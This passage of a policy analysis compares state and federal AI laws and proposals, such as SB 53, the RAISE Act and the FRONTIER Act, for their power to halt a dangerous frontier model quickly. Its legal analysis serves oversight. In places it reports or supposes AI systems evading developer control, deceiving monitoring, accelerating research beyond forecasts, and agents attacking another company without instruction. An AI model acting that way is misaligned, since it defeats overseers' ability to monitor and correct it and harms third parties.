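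Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. New York's legislators removed a similar requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS, and California's added one to SB 53 but later removed it. The Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties, including following its own framework, but does not certify that a model is safe.

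State officials will see less than the auditor does. The company must send them the audit report within 30 days but can remove trade secrets and security details, even if officials request the report. METR's readers also saw less than METR did after its work at Anthropic. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the unredacted audit on request.

### Can anyone stop a model?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act give no official the power to order a model stopped. Each state's attorney general can sue a large developer for a penalty if it misses a report, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework, but neither law's provisions on frontier developers mention an injunction. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no penalty under those provisions. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Latham & Watkins lists civil penalties as the sanction.

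The attorneys general could still try using older laws. California's unfair competition law allows the attorney general to seek an injunction against unlawful business practices. New York's attorney general has a similar power against businesses that break the law repeatedly or persistently, normally after giving five days' notice. The RAISE Act expressly preserves remedies under existing law, so a lawyer could argue that a developer that keeps violating the act should face an injunction as well as a fine.

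In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order on the day the attorney general asks for it. The judge can do so before hearing from the company if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts until a fuller hearing. In California, that hearing must normally take place within 15 days if the judge issued the order without hearing from the company.

Getting a court hearing is therefore less of an obstacle than identifying illegal conduct for the judge to prohibit. A court could order a developer to file an overdue report or follow its published framework, but it would find it much harder to order a pause in research that no law prohibits.

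### An AI office inside a bank regulator

New York put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and closed Signature Bank in March 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Its staff are used to receiving confidential incident reports from companies and penalizing those that report late. The office also has a broad power to write rules, which California's agency lacks, and may consider requiring more information from developers. It could perhaps make them report a sharp acceleration in their research before anyone is harmed.

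The department will also have contacts at large developers and money to run its office. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires each large developer to file a statement naming its main owners and three people responsible for answering government inquiries. Large developers will share the office's running costs, much as banks pay for their own supervision. If the office had 20 employees costing $250,000 each, five companies splitting the cost equally would each pay $1 million. The fees cover the cost of administering the Act and do not build up an emergency reserve like the FDIC's insurance fund.

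This registration resembles a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. But the Act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete and accurate statement, and no procedure for revoking one. A company that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. That adds up to $365,000 a year, which a frontier developer would hardly notice.

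The Act also does not give the office a bank examiner's powers. It does not authorize the office to enter a developer's premises, question its engineers or test its models, or to do anything comparable to taking over a failing bank. The department's examiners can read a balance sheet and check a company's security controls, but the office would have to hire people who could evaluate a training run. The law firm Davis Polk described the office as "as-yet-unnamed" in its summary of the Act.

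### Staff, money and reports so far

Staffing and budget figures for the three laws are hard to find. SB 53's provisions on frontier developers set no budget or staffing level for the Office of Emergency Services, which usually prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* asked whether that office would know what to do with a report of a deceptive model, and whether the attorney general's staff had the technical expertise to enforce the law. Developers will pay for New York's oversight but do not pay for California's.

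Only California has been able to require incident reports so far, and the public does not yet have an official count. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymized annual summaries on 1 January 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three states exempt the reports themselves from public records laws, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether an agency received a warning and ignored it.

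### The test case in New York

New York's law is the strongest of the three for acting quickly, because it combines a short deadline with an office that can write rules and knows whom to contact. But the law won't apply until January 2027. If the developer gave its warning in December 2026, only California's law would be in force, and that state's Office of Emergency Services could do little more than pass the information to other officials.

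Suppose the warning reaches New York on a Monday in January. The office would first have to establish that the Act applied, since it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The Act would not cover a model that the developer ran solely in California. The state would have a better claim if engineers in a Manhattan office were using the model.

On Tuesday the office could call the developer's named contacts and ask for the developer's latest assessment of risks from internal use. It could not penalize the company for missing the 72-hour deadline, because faster research is not a critical safety incident. The assessment might not be due for weeks. The office could forward any summary it already had to the attorney general or federal officials.

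By Wednesday, the attorney general's lawyers would be reading the developer's framework. If the developer had promised to restrict any model that accelerated research past a certain threshold, but had kept using this model anyway, the lawyers could accuse it of breaking the law and ask a judge for a temporary order under the state's older statutes. They might get the order by Friday, but they would need evidence that the model had passed the threshold, and the judge would have to accept that those statutes cover this kind of violation.

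However, the developer chooses what its framework promises and can rewrite it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so it could relax its threshold weeks before explaining the decision to the public. A developer whose framework never promised a pause could continue without changing the framework.

New York officials could ask such a company to stop, but they would have little to threaten it with. State legislators estimate that New York, California and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The states would have considerable leverage if they could suspend sales, but the RAISE Act doesn't give New York that power. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could at least have argued in court that using the model posed an unreasonable risk, whatever the company had promised in its own framework.

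## National proposals for licensing and emergency powers, 2023 to 2025

Neither California's SB 1047 nor four national proposals from the same period became law. Under SB 1047, the state's attorney general would have had to ask a judge to stop a dangerous model. Two of the national proposals would have let an official stop one by order, and the other two would have created a licensing or testing body.

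| | Blumenthal-Hawley framework (US, 2023) | Center for AI Policy's model bill (US, 2024) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US, 2025) | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Canada, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No emergency trigger | An imminent major security risk | Failure to take part in testing, which bars release | A serious risk of imminent harm |
| Who decides | An independent licensing body | The head of a new agency, or the President | The Energy Secretary runs the tests but cannot order a stop | A minister |
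| How long an order lasts | Not stated | Two months or six (accounts differ), or up to a year if the President declares an emergency | No orders; fines accrue daily | No limit stated |
| Appeal | Not stated | An appeal board, then the courts, for permits | None stated | No special appeal; ordinary court review |
| Staff, pay and money | Conflict-of-interest rules | Faster hiring, higher pay, income from fees and fines | None stated | A commissioner inside the ministry; no budget stated |

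### From a licensing plan to compulsory tests

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation in September 2023. It would have required companies developing advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Crowell's *Oversight of AI* explains that the body could have audited applicants. The framework was an outline and did not specify what officials could do if a licensed company's model suddenly became dangerous. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

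Two years later, the same senators introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would have given the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not have released its model and would have faced a fine of at least $1 million a day. That minimum is a thousand times what New York can charge a developer that fails to file its ownership statement.

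However, developers only had to take the tests, not pass them. The Energy Secretary could not have blocked a model that did badly, as long as its developer had cooperated. (A different Senate bill, from December 2024, would have banned the deployment of risky models, but AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists it as defunct.)

In the test case, the 2025 bill would have let the Secretary demand the model's weights on Monday. Its definition of a developer included a company that was only starting a training run, although the company might have argued that a purely internal model was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The Energy Department would have been well suited to examine the model, because its laboratories have classified facilities and some of the world's largest supercomputers. But the bill set no deadline for handing over the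 weights. Officials might have known much more by Friday, but they could not have stopped the company from using the model, because the bill restricted only release outside the company.

The bill also made a bad compute threshold hard to correct. The Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Mythos Preview apparently fell below the threshold, so the Secretary might have needed an act of Congress to test the model.

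The senators treated the programme as a way to gather evidence for later legislation. Within 360 days the Secretary would have sent Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering possible licensing requirements and extra funding. The programme would also have developed options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI development, welcomed the bill as an institutional foundation in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). But FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* noted that the Trump administration was moving away from safety regulation. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the latest action as the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. Senator Marsha Blackburn later included the testing programme in a broader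 AI proposal, according to her office's summary.

### Canada's ministerial order

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Under a short emergency clause, a minister who had reasonable grounds to believe that the use of a "high-impact system" created a serious risk of imminent harm could order whoever was responsible to stop using it or making it available. The clause did not require anyone to have broken a rule, and the words "stop using" could have covered a model that a company used only internally.

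The minister could have filed the order in the Federal Court, which would then have enforced it like one of its own. The clause set no end date. It also created no special appeal, so a company that wanted to challenge the order would have had to ask the court to review the minister's decision.

Canada's proposed power would have had two weaknesses in the test case. The government had left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so a minister could not have used the clause until those regulations existed. The bill also defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by individuals. A model that speeds up research inside a company causes none of these directly, so officials would have struggled to show that such harm was imminent.

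A senior official in the minister's department could have served as AI and Data Commissioner, but the bill did not guarantee the commissioner a budget or technical staff. The department also promoted Canada's AI industry, so the commissioner would have worked for a minister with reasons not to issue an order.

The bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Taylor Owen, a Canadian scholar of technology policy, later told parliamentarians that he was not sure Canada was still heading towards a single AI regulator. He expected separate bodies to oversee AI in their own sectors, according to remarks published by openparliament.ca. He did not know what legal emergency mechanisms Canada might already have, but thought they would deal with very different risks from those of consumer products.

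### The model bill's emergency powers

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published the most detailed plan for an AI emergency. The plan, called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, was model legislation that members of Congress could adopt.

The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. A company training a model with at least 10^24 operations would have had to register its plans and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of several benchmarks, the company would have had to stop training and report to the agency. The most capable models would have needed separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2024) goes through the bill section by section.

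Under the bill, a panel of three agency judges, chosen at random and helped by private technical evaluators, would have had 60 days to decide each application. A company that lost could have appealed to a board and then to a court. Since 60 days is far too long in an emergency, the bill had a separate section for those cases.

Under that section, the President could have declared an emergency over a national security risk from AI. Officials could then have suspended permits, ordered work on frontier models to stop, seized weights, cut off access to hardware, or imposed a moratorium on the whole industry. A final clause would have allowed any other lawful action that the agency's head considered necessary against an "imminent major security risk". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, writes in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism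 Comes for AI* that the agency could also have destroyed hardware and software, posted guards to keep people out of a site, and called on the FBI and federal marshals.

A presidential emergency could have lasted up to a year, after which only Congress could have extended it. The agency's head could also have acted alone. Chilson wrote that this official could shut down the entire frontier industry for six months. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe (2024) replied for the Center for AI Policy that the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved. Both could be right if six months was the maximum and the President had to approve anything longer than two. Either way, one official could have imposed a stop without anyone else's prior agreement. By contrast, the Treasury Secretary needed the support of two boards for the bank rescue of March 2023.

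Neither Mowshowitz nor Chilson describes a separate appeal against an emergency order. A company could presumably have sued, but anyone who ignored the order in the meantime would have risked a felony conviction and 10 to 25 years in prison, a much stronger deterrent than a fine.

The draft would also have let the agency hire faster than other federal bodies and pay up to 150% of base pay for many jobs. Its senior officials could not have owned AI shares or worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years, and could not have lobbied for three years after leaving. These rules protect against regulatory capture, but would have excluded many of the people best able to judge an unreleased model. The agency's income would have come from fees and fines, according to Chilson, who objected that this would encourage it to impose more of them. This income could have paid salaries, but would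 not necessarily have given the agency a reserve for a crisis.

The model bill would have handled the test case better than any law in force in December 2026. Before training began, the developer would have told the agency what it expected the model to be able to do and how it would respond if the model exceeded those expectations, possibly by halting the training run and informing the government. If the model then accelerated research far more than predicted, officials could have compared the warning with a forecast they already had on file. They would not have needed to wait for harm or prove that the company had broken a rule. The agency could legally have issued an order by Friday, assuming it had hired people who could judge the evidence.

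An experienced political organizer whom Mowshowitz asked to review the draft thought it well written but considered it a serious mistake to start a new agency instead of using an existing one. A new agency has to find offices, recruit examiners and learn to enforce its rules before it can handle an emergency.

The bill included provisions to protect the agency's decisions from delay. The agency could have skipped the waiting period that Congress normally gets to review major new rules if a delay would create a major security risk. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could have issued it again after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20%. A court could have weakened a stricter safety rule only if the agency had exceeded its authority, or if there was clear and convincing evidence that weakening it would pose no major security risk. Chilson called the bill the most authoritarian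 piece of technology legislation he had read. Mowshowitz, who broadly supported it, defended the power to skip the waiting period but wanted the 20% provision removed.

The bill had no congressional sponsor when Chilson wrote about it in 2024. By that July, the Center for AI Policy was asking Congress for more modest measures, including emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection (*CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*, 2024). The group announced a rewritten model bill in April 2025, but that version did not become law either. It exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, relied on private auditors, and offered compensation to innocent parties harmed by emergency measures (Center for AI Policy, 2025).

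### How US officials might have handled an emergency in 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* examined how the US government would handle AI emergencies without new powers. Wasil, Smith and two other researchers wrote three scenarios. In one, a company loses control of an AI that is speeding up its own research. In another, a foreign government steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, a model with published weights can help people make biological weapons. For each, the researchers asked whether officials would notice the threat, pass the information to someone senior, and respond in time.

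The scenario about AI research closely resembles the test case. A company's previous model made its research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggest the new one will make it ten times faster. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the leadership refuses because it fears a competitor. Some employees are worried enough to warn the government but do not know whom to call. METR's 2026 estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, roughly a doubling, is close to that of the scenario's older model.

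The researchers found a gap in President Biden's reporting rules, then in force. Companies had to report the results of formal safety tests, but not dangerous abilities their engineers noticed in other ways during development. Information could also stall within the government, because a junior official might not know where to send it, or a senior one might not understand why a model that was good at AI research threatened national security.

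Most of the study's ten recommendations concern preparation. Officials would regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, and place auditors inside companies whose models mattered for national security. Staff trained to recognize an AI emergency would answer a hotline. A dedicated office, modelled on the White House's pandemic office, would write response plans with phone numbers for company and data centre staff. Agencies would then rehearse those plans.

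These measures would supply information, staff and contacts, and many of them would cost little. But in the study, the government must also halt the dangerous model's development and secure its weights within 48 hours of detecting a threat, and none of the ten recommendations would create a new legal power to order that halt. Officials who followed all ten could recognize the emergency and still be looking for a legal basis to act four days later.

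### The argument over a licensing agency

The case for a licensing agency rested on speed. Officials with only days to act can't learn about a company from scratch, and a company has little reason to keep them informed unless it regularly needs something from them, such as a permit. Green-Lowe argued that private companies lacked the right incentives to deal with the danger themselves, so the government had to be ready to intervene quickly (Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, had told a House committee that the United States might need a new agency to license AI software.

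Opponents thought such an agency would mostly protect the companies that already had permits. They had good grounds, because under the model bill officials would have scored each applicant partly on its reputation and resources. Mowshowitz admitted that this could lock out newcomers, or let an administration deny a permit to someone it disliked. Chilson also objected that developers of open-source models would have had to identify their users, which is practically impossible once anyone can download a model.

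Green-Lowe answered that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that the bill required regulators to treat them fairly. Narrow systems such as weather forecasting could also have used a form less than two pages long. The $1 billion exemption in the 2025 version was a better answer, since it would have exempted almost every small developer. But it would not have helped a rival large enough to pass the threshold and too new to have a reputation.

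The critics also believed that the agency would restrict research to prevent imaginary disasters. Chilson argued that people who assign enormous value to avoiding human extinction can justify almost any restriction, however unlikely the danger. Ball (2025) describes a milder alternative, in which governments regulate the uses of AI and let developers experiment without a licence. Supporters of the agency replied that by the time the danger was proven, it could be too late to act. Regulating uses would also help little in the test case, because the model has no users outside the company.

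Some of these dangers look less speculative after the events of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to, and METR measured the kind of acceleration that *AI Emergency Preparedness* had presented as a hypothetical. Neither event was a catastrophe, so the critics can still say the worst predictions are unproven. They can also point to the June export order, which Lutnick issued on disputed evidence that a broad emergency power would not have improved.

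The June order also showed that a regulator can act fast without being in daily contact with a company. Lutnick acted within about a day with no inspector at Anthropic, while Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were in daily contact with the bank and still moved slowly. Regular contact seems to matter more for knowing whether to act and choosing a measure that fits the problem.

The events of 2026 did the most to undermine the idea that the country could avoid government control over releases by refusing to create a licensing agency. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift in the administration's position after Anthropic announced Mythos. By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation was complaining in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that officials regularly prevented releases "based on unspecified criteria". The favouritism and secrecy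 that critics feared from a licensing agency are at least as likely under this arrangement. Mowshowitz had asked in 2024 what the President should do about an imminent threat from an AI system if no law covered it, and suggested that the government already had the power to stop one in practice. Lutnick's letter largely supported that suggestion.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the model bill an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication. That objection remains untested, since the lawsuit over the June order ended too early to settle the question.

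The Center for AI Policy proposed licensing and emergency powers together, but Congress could adopt them separately. An official could have the power to suspend a dangerous model without having to approve every training run. Bills introduced in July 2026, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, again proposed emergency orders. If Congress adopted only the emergency power, it would still need another way to put inspectors inside the companies, because permit applications would have supplied much of the information used to decide on an order.

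## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model within days, even one that its developer uses only inside the company. The largest developers would also have to give continuing access to private inspectors, who would report to the government. The bill would not require a licence for each model.

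The bill's sponsors, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, first published a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The sponsors then turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. They introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

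The bill is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee is also due to consider it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, Reps. Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan group in urging House leaders to act on AI immediately (Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

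### How section 8 works

Section 8 of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets the Secretary restrict a model whose development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in the state laws, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

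- gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An order can cover all of a developer's work with the model or only particular people, purposes or means of access. For instance, the Secretary could forbid a company from using a model to design its successor but let safety staff keep testing it. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It also binds affiliated companies and anyone who knowingly helps the developer break it, which could include a cloud provider.

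Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Without that rule, a developer could get around the order by switching to a slightly altered copy.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing the full finding or any technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to respond and to fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum time for this step, and the Secretary can skip it if the risk is too imminent, after explaining why in writing. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue a second one on the same facts.

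A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If Commerce has published test methods that bear on the question, the Secretary must apply them first. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it.

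The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but also chooses the hearing officer.

No court can review a provisional order until a final order follows, except to hear a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the judge suspends it.

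Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. A developer that ignored a single restriction for 45 days would owe up to $450 million. Anyone who wilfully broke the order would also face up to ten years in prison, which might deter people at a company rich enough to consider paying the penalty.

The Secretary must send each order to four congressional committees within three days. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

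### An order from referral to expiry

Suppose a private inspector at a large developer concludes on Monday 5 March 2029 that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. (The example is set in 2029 because developers might not have to admit these inspectors before the middle of 2028, even if Congress passed the bill at the start of 2027.)

| Date in 2029 | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 8 March | | The inspector's 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary run out |
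| Friday 9 March | 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, and the developer must comply |
| Monday 12 March | 3 | Congressional committees must have a copy |
| Monday 19 March | 10 | The developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day |
| Wednesday 18 April | 40 | The Secretary must decide |
| Friday 20 April | 42 | The Secretary issues a final order, which replaces the provisional one |
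| Monday 23 April | 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
| Thursday 19 July | 132 | The final order expires unless the Secretary renews it |

If the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, five days remain to issue a final order. A quicker decision ends the provisional order sooner, because the order also lapses seven days after the decision. The Secretary gains nothing by delaying the hearing, since a final order cannot be issued until the developer has received the decision. If the developer does not ask for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the 10 days have passed.

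### Private inspectors with a duty to report

The bill calls the private inspectors "independent verification organizations". A developer would have to hire one if it had earned more than $5 billion in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion developing AI. The inspectors could demand unredacted records, talk to staff and examine systems. They would assess risks from internal use as well as from products.

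At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it. If new information overturned an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplementary report. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time and read the evidence behind any report.

Unlike METR, a verifier would have a legal right to information and would answer to the agency that could issue an order. Its role would be close to that of an embedded supervisor, except that the developer would choose the verifier and, presumably, pay it. Commerce would have to write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence. GAO would check each year whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

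The standard that verifiers apply could also delay a warning. Verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. They would have to refer a model to the Secretary only if it failed this test and also posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that expected enormous benefits from faster medical research might accept a danger that officials would not.

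Developers below the top tier would face a weaker check. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, again over three years, would need a yearly audit. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, and that only verifiers at the very large developers would judge whether safety practices were good enough.

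The revenue requirement leaves out companies that might keep their best models to themselves. A developer financed by investors could spend $10 billion, sell very little, and never need a verifier. Investors put large sums into companies that disclose almost nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions the start-up Safe Superintelligence, which was worth about $32 billion and had roughly 320 words on its website.

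Officials would get other information from the companies. All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm: theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control of a model, and deception that undermines the developer's monitoring. The state laws mostly require reports only after someone is hurt. Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

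The same large developers would have to register, name their main owners, and give Commerce three contacts. The penalty for not doing so would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. Employees and members of the public could report incidents confidentially, but the bill doesn't protect employees from being fired for reporting.

### Start dates, staff and money

| Part of the bill | When it would start |
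|---|---|
| Emergency orders and limits on state laws | On enactment |
| Channels for incident reports and internal-risk summaries; rules for frameworks and verifiers | Within 180 days |
| Safety frameworks, yearly audits and registered contacts | After one year |
| Verifiers at the largest developers | One year after Commerce licenses the first verifier with room for a client |

If Commerce used all 180 days to write the rules and licensed a verifier immediately, the largest developers would have about 18 months before they had to hire one. Until then, the Secretary would be in much the same position as Lutnick was in June 2026, able to order a company to stop but dependent on voluntary testing, incident reports and tips to know when to do so.

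The bill does not authorize any spending, raise pay for technical staff or speed up hiring. Commerce could charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days, license the verifiers and review incident reports, all from Commerce's ordinary budget. The Secretary could appoint the Under Secretary quickly, because the appointment would not need Senate approval.

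Verifiers would shift much of the cost of testing to developers. But Commerce would still need its own experts to judge a referral in a few days and defend the decision at a hearing a few weeks later. CAISI could supply some of them, although the FRONTIER Act does not mention it. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would give Commerce 60 days to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, according to the text posted by the House Science Committee (2026).

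### The test case and the word "imminent"

With every part of the bill in force, officials could meet the Friday deadline. On Monday the developer would warn an Under Secretary who already had its registered contacts and latest summary of internal risks. On Tuesday Commerce could order an extra assessment from a verifier who already knew the developer's staff and systems. The Secretary could give the developer until Thursday to propose a remedy, then serve a provisional order on Friday. Section 8 explicitly mentions internal use, so government lawyers would not have to argue over the meaning of "deploy".

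They would have to argue over the trigger instead. Faster AI research is not one of the three dangers the bill lists, so the Secretary would need to show that it could lead to one of them, most plausibly a model that evades its developer's control and causes mass harm. The incident must involve "a frontier model", but not necessarily the restricted one, so the Secretary could point to the successor the company was about to build. Evidence that the current model had already evaded monitoring would make this much easier to argue than productivity figures alone.

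The bill does not make clear whether the Secretary can act when the harm might still be a year away. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus in a faulty freezer creates a present risk, even if an outbreak may be years away. If "present" is read that way, the Secretary can act on any catastrophic risk that already exists, and the word "imminent" adds almost nothing. Courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, so the developer would argue that the harm itself must be near.

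The developer would probably have to stop on Friday under either reading, because it could not argue this in court until the Secretary issued a final order. The Secretary would then have 45 days to turn a preliminary judgment into a full finding. METR took eleven weeks to estimate how much research had sped up at Anthropic, though a verifier with months of experience inside the company might work faster.

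Securing the weights would be harder than stopping the model's use. The bill counts the "storage" of a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but section 8 lets the Secretary restrict only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could forbid the company to use the model until it had protected the weights, but the company could instead stop using the model and leave the weights unprotected, and thieves might still reach them.

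### Powerful models below the threshold

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later stages such as reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

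The Secretary could not issue a new emergency order against a model below the threshold, however dangerous it was. Its developer would not have to report incidents involving it either. (An order against a larger model could still cover a smaller one that the developer trained on its outputs afterwards.)

The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. This is odd, because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best separates dangerous models from the rest, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Suppose a dangerous skill takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year, and the amount halves every year. Next year, developers could train a model with that skill using exactly 10^26 operations, and the law would not cover it. The Under Secretary would then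 have good reason to lower the threshold but would need an act of Congress to do it.

Congress could fix this by letting the Under Secretary change the threshold in either direction, or by adding a capabilities test, as the EU has done. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure smaller companies that regulators could not extend the law to them later. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said it focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. But the bill already exempts smaller companies from its most expensive duties by setting minimum levels of revenue and spending, so a lower compute threshold would not subject them to those duties.

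### Would the bill have blocked the June export order?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken substantially for that reason, and the action would be unenforceable. This clause is presumably meant to prevent orders like the one of June 2026, but it might not have stopped that order.

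Lutnick's letter had the effect of restricting deployment, but it cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, which is not on the bill's list of catastrophic dangers. Anthropic could have replied that the real reason was the jailbreak, since Sacks had publicly compared it to a cyberweapon. It would then have had to persuade a judge that officials were acting substantially because of an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, even though the letter mentioned no such risk. A Secretary who wanted to avoid the clause could cite only foreign access in the next letter.

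The clause is also limited to frontier models, and Kaplan's statement leaves open whether Fable 5 would have met the compute threshold. If Fable 5 fell below 10^26 operations, the government could have used export controls exactly as it did, without any of section 8's safeguards.

The clause might have had more effect on the request to hold back GPT-5.6, because it covers any action whose purpose is to limit deployment, and perhaps informal pressure too. If officials had made the request because they feared a catastrophe, OpenAI could have asked a court to declare the request unlawful. But OpenAI probably would not have sued, because it needed the government's goodwill.

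Having only one route also means that if the Secretary wrongly decided that a model was safe, the President could not ask another department to use its own powers against the same catastrophic risk. The President would have to persuade or replace the Secretary, which could take much of the week.

### Protection against political misuse

Section 8 addresses most of the complaints that Anthropic and members of Congress made about the June order. The Secretary would have to state the basis for any emergency order and the conditions for ending it. The company would usually get a chance to fix the problem first, and Congress would receive a copy of the order without having to ask.

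These safeguards are weakest in the first 45 days, when the Secretary, whom the President can remove at will, makes the decision alone. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, but appoints that official and does not need their agreement.

A Secretary could misuse a provisional order and then let it lapse. The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 would both have fitted easily within 45 days. Without a final order, the company could challenge only the constitutionality of the power itself in court. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to section 8 and to the Secretary's authority, but it does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech, which is what Judge Lin found in the Pentagon case. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims entirely, so a judge might hear such a case anyway.

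A court could review an emergency order after it took effect without delaying it. The argument for keeping judges out at first is that officials will have incomplete evidence in the first week, and a judge might release a dangerous model before officials understood it. Congress could, for example, allow review after two weeks and still tell judges to give the Secretary's technical judgment considerable weight. Requiring a second official to agree would delay the order, though probably only by hours, judging by the bank rescue of March 2023, when two boards had to agree.

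### Support, criticism and state laws

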